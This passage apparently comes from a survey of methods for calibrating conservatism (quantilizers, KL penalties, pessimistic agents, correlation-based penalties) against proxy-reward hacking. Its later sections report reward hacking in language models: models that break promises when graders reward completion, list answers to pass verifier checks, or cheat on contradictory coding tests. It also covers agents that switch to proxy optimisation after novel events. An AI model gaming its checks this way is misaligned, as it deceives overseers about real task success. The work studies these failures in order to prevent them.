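With one configuration for every dataset, the method averaged 85.6 on the three robots and 84.9 on the mazes, slightly better than XQL tuned for each dataset. But it adds two settings, one for how far the value estimates generalize beyond recorded actions and one for how closely the policy stays to the data. Varying either from 0.25 to 4 changed scores by less than three points on the three datasets tested.

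The method did worse on SafetyHalfCheetah, a task from a benchmark with safety constraints. It scored 60.3, compared with 66.2 for tuned XQL, 70.2 for imitation and 73.6 for the recorded behaviour. All seven methods in the comparison scored below the recorded behaviour, so a designer would have done better to keep the existing policy.

The distributional assumption is also only approximate. On three datasets, the cumulative distribution of prediction errors differed from the one the assumption implies by up to 13 or 14 percentage points, and a normal distribution fit even worse. With about 8,000 samples, chance would rarely produce a gap above 1.5 points.

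A more basic limitation is that β(s) measures the spread of estimated values and does not depend on how much harm is tolerable. In the running example, both percentiles fall on ordinary plans that score 1, so the estimated β is zero and the method uses its minimum of 0.1. Its policy update applies the exponential weighting twice, which halves the effective coefficient to 0.05. At that value, an assistant that knew the reference policy exactly would carry out the harmful plan 99.8% of the time.

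### Letting the user choose at run time

Swazinna and colleagues leave the choice to the person operating the system. Their method, LION, trains a single policy that takes a dial setting between 0 and 1 as an extra input. During training, it draws a setting at random and maximizes

dial · predicted reward − (1 − dial) · squared distance from the original policy's action.

With a setting of 0, the policy imitates the original policy, and with a setting of 1, it pursues only predicted reward. The predicted reward is the lowest prediction from an ensemble of models. Most of the random settings fall near 0 or 1, because the extremes are harder to learn than the values between them. A related approach conditions the value function on a confidence level instead.

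On the 16 industrial datasets, performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell as the dial increased. At its best setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of them. That comparison chooses the setting with hindsight, so Swazinna and colleagues also simulated a cautious operator who starts near the original behaviour, loosens the setting in small steps and goes back as soon as performance drops. They compared LION with separate MOPO policies trained at different penalty weights:

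| Original policy | Final dial setting | LION's return | MOPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Optimized | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The MOPO search never moved more than one step from its starting point because performance varied erratically between neighbouring weights. Training one policy for all settings makes the policy's behaviour change more smoothly from one setting to the next.

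LION has no value function, so it relies on simulating whole episodes, and model errors build up over long ones. Imitation may also be difficult if the data came from several operators with different habits.

A conservatism dial moves tuning from training to deployment, so each new setting is still an online test. The operator also needs to see a small drop in performance before a large one to know when to turn the dial back. If the harm is a one-in-a-million event, performance can keep improving until the system carries out the harmful plan, and turning the dial back then does not undo the damage.

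## Calibration when the true objective and the catastrophe cannot be observed

An operator can correct a badly set conservatism parameter only after noticing that something has gone wrong. Some rules set the parameter without that warning and without measuring the true reward everywhere, but each still needs a number that cannot be learned from the system's ordinary behaviour, such as a prior belief, a correlation or a base rate of harm.

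### A Bayesian agent that avoids unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent for harms that nobody can describe in advance. The agent gives every world-model ν in a large collection a prior probability w(ν) and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it considers only the most probable models, taking just enough for their combined probability to reach the credible mass m. A policy's *pessimistic value* is its lowest expected reward in any of those models, and the agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

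If the pessimistic value is zero for every policy, the agent defers to its mentor. Otherwise, it samples a world-model and a mentor model from its beliefs, and defers if the sampled mentor would get more reward in the sampled world than the best pessimistic value plus a random positive amount.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the assistant deleting a company's backups, and let μ be the true world-model. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

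1 − (1 − m) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its life. The constant w(μ) is the agent's prior probability for the true model. The constant c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ), where μ_E is a model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof has four steps:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them. The probability of μ_E stays at exactly c_E times that of μ.
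2. The models that the agent ignores have a total probability below 1 − m. If μ_E is more probable than that, the agent must be considering it.
3. While the agent considers μ_E, any policy that would now cause E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.
4. Unlucky observations can lower the probability of μ, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. This limits the chance that μ_E drops out of consideration.

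The table shows how close m must be to 1 for a tolerance of 1%:

| w(μ) | c_E | Largest allowed 1 − m |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

If the prior halves with each extra bit in a model's description, the first row corresponds to a world that takes 20 bits to specify and a catastrophe that takes 10 more. A realistic world would take far more than 20 bits.

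Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) is less of an obstacle than it looks. If the mentor chooses the first N actions, the agent can use its beliefs after those actions as its new prior, and by then the true model may be quite probable. The second row shows how much this helps. However, time under a mentor doesn't change c_E, because μ and μ_E predict the same observations as long as the mentor avoids the catastrophe.

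The designer therefore needs a lower limit on c_E, which amounts to a limit on how complicated a catastrophe can be. One limit covers all catastrophes above it because the same dip in the probability of μ causes every failure. But the rule also applies to harmless new events of similar complexity, such as the first email to a new supplier, so a very pessimistic agent may defer often. The paper proves that deferral becomes rare in the long run and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but it gives no bound on how long this takes.

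The guarantee also does not cover events that the mentor causes or repeats of events that have already happened. The agent is an idealization that nobody could run with a realistic collection of models.

The value of m also does not measure the agent's distance from the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. No matter how close m is to 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer can eventually tell the agent from the mentor.

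### Penalties based on the proxy's correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. This is much weaker than the unhackability that Skalse and colleagues studied.

To derive the penalty, rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled proxy Ẑ and the rescaled true reward Z. The mismatch Ẑ − rZ then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from π₀ to π changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average mismatch under π is therefore at most √(1−r²)·√χ², which rearranges to

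E_π[Z] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_π[Ẑ] − √(1−r²) · √χ² ).

In the proxy's original units, the system should maximize E_π[R̂] − σ√(1−r²)·√χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. In tasks with many steps, χ² compares how often π and the reference policy reach each state and take each action there.

Liu and colleagues calculate the exact worst case. Any rescaled true reward with correlation r equals r·Ẑ plus √(1−r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, this second part is low wherever the new policy acts more often than the reference policy did. The true reward is then

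r · E_π[Ẑ] − √(1−r²) · √( χ² − E_π[Ẑ]² ),

so the penalty's weight relative to the proxy is √(1−r²)/r.

The last two columns below apply both bounds to a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a normally distributed proxy. They give the guaranteed change in true reward from the reference policy, in standard deviations:

| r | Weight σ√(1−r²), with σ = 1 | Weight √(1−r²)/r | Guarantee, Laidlaw | Guarantee, Liu |
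|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 | +0.50 | +0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −12.3 | −2.2 |

The weights differ greatly at low r, but both bounds become positive at the same point, r ≈ 0.81 for this quantilizer. Either both bounds guarantee that a policy beats the reference policy or neither does, but the best policy under one bound may not be the best under the other.

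Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy ignores the political cost of lockdowns. In the tomato-watering task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives true reward at the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
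|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The chi-squared penalty did better than the other penalty in every setting, though only slightly for the language model, and it worked over a wider range of coefficients.

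Laidlaw and colleagues picked those coefficients by their true reward, but Liu and colleagues chose r without it, by training a policy at each value and keeping the one with the best estimated worst case. The last column lists which of the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 beat the reference policy on true reward:

| Environment | Reference policy | Laidlaw's method | Worst-case method | r chosen | r that beat the reference |
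|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | 0.7 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | 0.9 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | 0.4 | 0.2–0.6 |

No single r worked in all four environments, but the selection rule picked a value that worked in each. At r = 0.1, the trained policies did worse than the reference policy in all four, although in theory setting r too low should be safe because the set of possible true rewards then includes worse ones.

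The reported worst cases suggest a problem with training rather than with the formula. On the rescaled rewards, the reference policy scores exactly zero in the worst case, while the chosen policies scored −268 in traffic, −63 in the pandemic task and −1.7 in the insulin task. Training had not found the policy that the formula specifies, so the improvements in true reward came without a guarantee.

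### Estimating the correlation

Once a designer has true-reward labels for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, Liu and colleagues suggest computing a confidence interval for the correlation r with the standard Fisher transformation and using the lower end as the value of r. With 10,000 samples and a measured r of 0.9, the interval runs from about 0.896 to 0.904. The method assumes roughly normal data, and rare catastrophes violate that assumption.

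In one version of the running example, one draft in 50 is unusually good, with a reward of 1.5. Suppose the proxy is right about every plan except the harmful one, whose true reward is −1,000. A sample of 10,000 drafts will probably contain no harmful plan. If so, the measured correlation is exactly 1, both formulas set the penalty to zero, and the assistant always carries out the harmful plan.

The true correlation r is only about 0.06. If the designer knows this value and uses it to set Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, the assistant in this example chooses a good plan almost every time, with a 0.01% chance of harm. But ordinary sampling gives nearly the worst possible estimate of r.

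A correlation also gives no information about actions that the reference policy never takes, whose true reward could be arbitrarily low without changing r. The formulas exclude such actions because χ² becomes infinite, but in practice a neural network estimates the probability ratios, and an undertrained network can give a finite estimate. In the traffic task, the policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method spent about 0.04% of its time on states and actions that the reference policy never visited. Liu and colleagues trained the ratio-estimating network for longer, and their policy spent no time on them.

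For the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no unvisited behaviour under any method, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare cases.

### How many harmless samples bound the base rate

The rules for q, and the rules that derive β or K from a tolerance for harm, need an upper limit on p0, the reference policy's chance of causing harm. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. If n independent samples are all harmless, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

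1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n.

Ten thousand harmless drafts show only that p0 is below about 0.00037. To lower this limit to one in a million, reviewers must read 3.7 million drafts without finding a harmful one.

Under the rule q ≥ p0/T, calibrating a quantilizer takes a sample of about 3.7/(qT) drafts, which is 37,000 at q = 0.01 and a tolerance T of 1%. A designer could instead review only the drafts the quantilizer selects, which takes about 3.7/T, or 370 drafts. The quantilizer must still rank about 37,000 drafts in total, but the proxy can score those automatically. The result of this smaller test applies only to that proxy and that q, whereas a limit on p0 covers every proxy.

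Very rare harmful outputs are easier to measure if we make them more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They create an unsafe version of a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from that version and have a judge mark harmful outputs. They then weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an output that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce counts as one thousandth of a case.

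The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The brute-force checks used 10,000 samples per request, so they could not confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. If the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harm that the original model can cause, a small sample will also tend to miss it.

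Angell and colleagues also show that a few samples can be misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse them. When it gave its single most likely response, it complied with 1.6%. With 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74%. Harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate of p0 for one request may be far off for another.

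Nazeri and colleagues add a lower limit on p0 that doesn't depend on statistical confidence. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible responses, steering towards harmful ones, and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The true p0 is at least that sum. This limit can only rule out settings, because the search may miss some harmful responses. For example, if the search finds harmful responses with a total probability of 10⁻⁵ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁴, the rule rejects any q below 0.1, but q = 0.1 could still be too small.

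All these estimates rely on a judge to recognize harm from the output alone, so they measure only the rate of harm it can recognize and omit harmful plans that look ordinary until someone carries them out.

### Calibrating with a few true labels

A designer who can obtain some true-reward labels can use them to set the parameter directly. *HedgeTune*, an algorithm from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, does this for best-of-n sampling and two variants. It requires the proxy and true scores for a set of responses, but no access to the language model.

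Best-of-n selects a response at percentile u by proxy reward with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average true reward at any n is the average of the labelled true scores, each weighted by that density. The algorithm finds the n at which this average stops rising, so the designer doesn't have to test each n separately.

Suppose the true reward equals the percentile u, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. The average true reward is 0.49 at n = 1, peaks at 0.81 around n = 10 and falls to 0.36 at n = 100. If the designer labels 200 random responses, there is a 13% chance that none comes from the top 1%. In that case, raising n would always appear to increase the true reward.

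Collecting the labels elsewhere can reduce this problem. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use labels to correct a judge before training a model against it. They show that the trained model falls short of the best achievable KL-penalized true reward by at most

C · V / (2β),

where β is the KL coefficient. V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the responses chosen for labelling. C is a coverage factor, which is large if training can make some response much more likely than it was in the labelled sample. When labels come from the reference policy, C can reach a million in the running example, so even a tiny V guarantees little.

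The paper's theory of rare errors assumes K bad responses that the judge overrates, with a combined probability of ε under the reference policy. If each label corrects only the response it belongs to, making the judge safe to optimize takes roughly (K/ε)·ln K labels on typical responses. A better source of responses reduces this to about K·ln K labels, and no source can do substantially better.

That better source is the *envelope distribution*, which weights each response by the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within a set distance of the current judge. To sample from it, Dandapanthula and colleagues train a model against the uncorrected judge, then accept or reject its outputs so that less common ones appear more often.

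In the running example, reading drafts from an assistant trained at β = 0.05 would be enough to expose the harmful plan almost at once, because 99.8% of them contain it. The envelope's reweighting matters when the judge overrates several responses by different amounts and the most overrated one would hide the rest.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the idea on clinical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model supplied the reference scores and another rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes:

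| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, typical notes labelled | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, envelope notes labelled | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, while the same number of envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

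Envelope sampling still needs limits on how far the judge may be from the true reward, because these limits determine which responses receive extra weight. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that designers typically cannot verify these limits. The labellers must also recognize the error when they see it, and the clinical experiment used a language model instead of physicians.

### Why feedback from the proxy alone is not enough

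No amount of proxy data can replace the information in true labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for training in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each response. They assume the verifier accepts every correct response but may also accept some wrong ones.

Suppose a verifier accepts two programs because both pass its tests, but one solves the task and the other has memorized the test answers. The prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients would all be the same if the roles were reversed, so no one can tell from the complete training record which program solves the task.

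Three limits follow:

- **Detection.** The record looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. A monitor that raises the alarm in 90% of runs with errors also raises it in 90% of runs without any.
- **Identification.** Even if the designer knows that errors exist, any monitor that labels an accepted response is wrong at least half the time in some world that fits the record.
- **Control.** No adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. An update that suppresses the memorized program in one world suppresses the correct program in the other.

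The third limit applies to regularization. A KL or chi-squared penalty depends on the probabilities of the two programs. Those probabilities are the same in both worlds, so the penalty pushes the system in the same direction whichever program is correct.

The quantilizer's bound is consistent with this. A designer who knows that the reference policy rarely makes harmful errors has information about correctness that did not come from the verifier, and that information rules out many of the possible worlds. The correlation r and the constant c_E play a similar role. If the designer derives any of these numbers from proxy scores alone, the guarantee no longer holds.

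Moya and colleagues propose *audits*, which reveal whether individual responses accepted by the verifier are correct. Their method uses the results to adjust each training update. They prove that the adjustment makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely at the current policy, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pressure towards errors. In a language-model experiment, verifier reward had been rising while correctness fell, and auditing some of the responses made correctness rise again. Auditors must still choose which responses to check, as labellers must in envelope sampling.

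## Whether a fixed setting stays safe as the optimizer grows stronger

Developers who calibrate a conservatism parameter for one system often go on to improve that system without repeating the calibration. An upgrade can change three things:

- **Search.** The system gets better at finding high-scoring plans among those already available.
- **Options.** The system gains new tools or finer control, so its plans can do more.
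- **Reference policy.** A more capable model supplies the behaviour that the system must stay close to.

Each method's guarantee responds differently:

| Method | Better search | More options | More capable reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile size q | 1/q bound holds | bound holds, but expected cost C may rise | bound holds, but C may rise |
| KL budget K | limit on harm holds | limit holds for the new base rate p0 | limit holds for the new p0 |
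| KL coefficient β | holds only if β allows for the best possible policy | fails if the highest proxy reward rises | needs a new p0 and average proxy reward |
| Impact weight λ | fails if search finds a harmful plan with more reward or less measured impact | each new harmful plan can raise the lower limit on λ | uses no reference policy |
| Lower confidence bound | holds if the margins cover every action | margins must grow with the number of actions | uses no reference policy |

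### Where the guarantees break

A quantilizer's bound still holds when search improves, because the quantilizer caps every action's probability regardless of how the proxy ranks the actions. Better search only brings the system closer to the exact quantilizer, to which the bound applies.

A KL coefficient that looked safe with a weak optimizer can fail with a strong one. At β = 0.05, the best policy in the running example does harm 99.8% of the time. But an optimizer that tries only 1,000 drafts during training has a 0.1% chance of finding the harmful plan, so a designer who uses it to tune β will almost certainly see no harm. Deriving β from a tolerance avoids this problem because the derivation assumes the best policy for that β.

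An impact weight is more fragile. With λ = 2, an ordinary plan totals 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the harmful plan totals 2 − 2 = 0. If better search finds a harmful plan with a proxy reward of 3 and the same impact, its total is 1 and the assistant carries it out. Raising λ doesn't help, because the assistant still carries out that plan at any λ below 3 and does nothing above 3. Capping the task reward at 2 prevents this, but if search finds a harmful plan whose measured impact is only 0.7, that plan totals 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 and still beats the ordinary plan.

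Lower confidence bounds lose less protection as the optimizer grows stronger. With N possible actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) for an action with n results. With 1,000 results and δ = 0.05, going from two actions to a million only doubles the margin, from 0.047 to 0.094. An action with no data gets the lowest possible value. However, developers usually set the margin smaller than the theory requires, and better search is then more likely to find an action whose error exceeds it. Cohen and Hutter's Bayesian guarantee doesn't depend on weak search, since their agent already plans perfectly.

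Giving an assistant new options can make its existing plans more dangerous. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a careless instruction to transfer money. The instruction is harmless until the company connects the assistant to its bank account. Then p0 rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. With q = 0.01, the limit on the probability of harm rises from 0.01% to 10%, even though neither the reference policy nor q has changed.

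A more capable reference policy can produce good plans more often, which lets the designer use a larger q. But it may also produce more harmful plans, or ones that reviewers no longer recognize as harmful, so the designer has to estimate C or p0 again.

### Why closeness to an imitation is not closeness to a person

Developers usually have only a model trained to imitate the trusted policy, not the policy itself. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to this model while moving infinitely far from the person the model imitates.

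Their counterexample has a single action that the agent can take or not take. The person never takes it, the imitation takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitation exactly. The three divergences are:

- person from imitation: −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats
- agent from imitation: 0 nats
- agent from person: infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does

Training an imitator minimizes KL(person‖imitation), which averages over what the person does. The penalty is large if the imitator gives low probability to something people often do, but almost zero if it gives a little probability to something they never do. A reinforcement learner can then learn to take those actions if the proxy rewards them. In the running example, suppose no human would draft the harmful plan, but the imitation gives it a one-in-a-million chance. That error adds only a millionth of a nat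 to KL(person‖imitation), yet a budget of 13.8 nats lets the assistant carry out the plan every time.

### The theorem on simple unprecedented events

To see whether a better imitator would help, Cohen and colleagues study an ideal one based on Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives each a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in the model's program. Its predictions, ξ, average over all these models.

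Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the agent being about to email the White House. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. The theorem concerns the moment when E first happens. For any value v below the highest achievable proxy value, some policy π earns more than v from then on, with

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d.

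U is the proxy objective, and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for planning and for a few "if" statements. A slightly different choice of v can make the third term smaller. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit than the proof supports.)

The proof has four steps:

1. For each model of the demonstrator, construct a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the proxy almost perfectly.
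2. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of demonstration data can separate them.
4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-perfect optimizer gives it.

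Cohen and Hutter make their agent cautious with the same kind of twin, one that predicts disaster after E. In this theorem, the twin instead predicts that the trusted human will start optimizing the proxy, which allows the agent to do the same.

The KL penalty does not grow with the length of the agent's life. The agent can imitate the reference policy without penalty, wait for a simple new event and then switch to a new behaviour. Suppose the KL divergence from switching, Δ, is 500 bits, or about 347 nats. At β = 0.1, the agent incurs a one-time penalty of about 35 units of reward. If the new behaviour earns an extra 0.01 per step, it makes up for the penalty in about 3,500 steps. No fixed β prevents the switch if the agent's life is long enough.

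Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous, for example because a sufficiently capable agent would take control of how people reward it. Under that assumption, a safe lifetime budget must be below the theorem's limit. They call d small but do not calculate Δ for a real system, so the theorem does not show whether a budget of 10 or 20 nats is safe.

More demonstrations barely raise the limit. They only use up simple events, so the events still to come are more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step counts as an event. Step 10^(10^10) has a very short description, so there is a simple event ahead until that step arrives. A short-lived agent would never reach it but could meet other novelty.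 Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof also matters for quantilizers because it bounds the probability ratio for every course of action, not just the average. After E, an ideal imitator assigns near-perfect proxy optimization a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), even if the human would never attempt it. The 1/q bound still holds, but p0 has a lower limit that more demonstrations barely reduce.

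Limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, so a limit of 0.1 would let the assistant do harm 10% of the time, however small p0 was. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones optimal for the proxy, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

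### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their chat experiment, in which an agent writes a teacher's lines and Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, writes the student's. A separate sentiment model scored each of the agent's replies between 0 and 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The untuned Mixtral also served as the reference policy, and each chat ended after 256 tokens.

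They could not find a constant per-token coefficient that worked, so they built a hard limit into the agent's network. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's to use that amount. The total budget rose from zero to 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

Both groups of agents learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5, and the short turns left room for more rewards. The 20-nat agents used much of their KL budget early to establish this pattern, and continuing it used little more. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents did not have enough budget for that change and produced silence less reliably.

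GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first-named policy:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Next, they doubled the chat length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average allowance per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. The lower allowance per token therefore didn't make the teacher behave more like Mixtral, as it should have if KL per token measured safety. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total KL instead.

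The experiment used one task and seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat run because its agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a person's with only a small KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm that near-optimal strategies are simple in general. They add that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that their agent and reference model were too weak to test the theorem directly.

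Real imitators can also fail in the opposite direction, by becoming more certain in unfamiliar situations instead of less. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found this in neural networks that imitate experts in robot tasks. The KL penalty then pulled the agent strongly towards the networks' bad predictions. If a network's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, the penalty for the same difference in average action rises a hundredfold. Agents learned much better with a different kind of imitator that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations. This imitator gives the agent more freedom in new situations, which helps when the reward is right, but Cohen and colleagues warn about that freedom when the reward is wrong.

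### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic imitator*. It keeps the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. With two plausible models, for example:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the customer | 69% | 40% | 40% |
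| Phone the customer | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Delete the account | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 30% |

If the true model of the demonstrator is among the models kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within K nats of the imitator is then also within K nats of the demonstrator, which removes the gap in the Bernoulli example. If the demonstrator would never do something, an agent with a finite K cannot do it either.

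The designer sets a cutoff α, and the imitator drops any model whose probability falls below α times the total probability of that model and all models at least as likely. To keep the true model with probability 1 − δ, α must be below δ times that model's prior probability, or about 10⁻⁸ for a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 1%. The imitator's requests for help become rare in the long run, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

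Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also expect the restriction to limit how far an agent can surpass humans.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent pessimistic about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible. Once it consistently earns high rewards, it expects little gain from a new scheme and sees a risk of a large loss. Suppose it already earns 0.9, a new scheme would otherwise earn 1, and L is 1,000. The agent rejects the scheme if it thinks the chance of getting −1,000 is more than about 0.01%. The agent also hands control to a mentor when its predicted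 value falls below a threshold.

Some experimental evidence supports relying on pessimism instead of a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without one, even though they moved far from the reference policy. The comparison used only one training algorithm, so it does not show what a stronger optimizer would find.

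### Reward hacking as capability increases

The classic experiments on this question varied an agent's capability while keeping the proxy fixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks. As capability increased, true reward fell for five of the nine, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. In a traffic task, small networks learned to merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped on the ramp, the same hack that Laidlaw and colleagues observed.

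Longer training in an Atari game first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More capability did not always cause harm, since larger networks flew a plane better and earned more true reward when the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting. Because true reward can drop abruptly as capability grows, tuning a parameter with a small model may not reveal the problem.

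Recent studies of language models find that reward hacking can grow during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what its automatic grader rewarded, then gave it a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise:

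| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. Resetting the reference policy to a late checkpoint like this one may also raise p0.

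Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east. A model could pass the check by listing the eastbound trains instead. Starting from identical models, the gap between apparent and real success grew when models were trained on this check, but stayed near zero when the check renamed the trains. GPT-5-mini also used the shortcut more often when given more computation at run time, with 0 uses at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All these results come from one kind of puzzle.

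In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate on a separate coding test rose from 4% before training to 41% after both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

Moya and colleagues explain how this growth can reinforce itself. As hacks make up more of the responses that a verifier accepts, they contribute more to each training update, which favours further hacks. Learning to produce correct responses can strengthen or offset this effect, depending on whether that learning also promotes hacks. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the share of hacks among accepted responses rises from 10% to 30%. The verifier's score improves, but correct responses fall from 54% to 49% of all responses.

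Comparisons between finished models give less consistent results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. But the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

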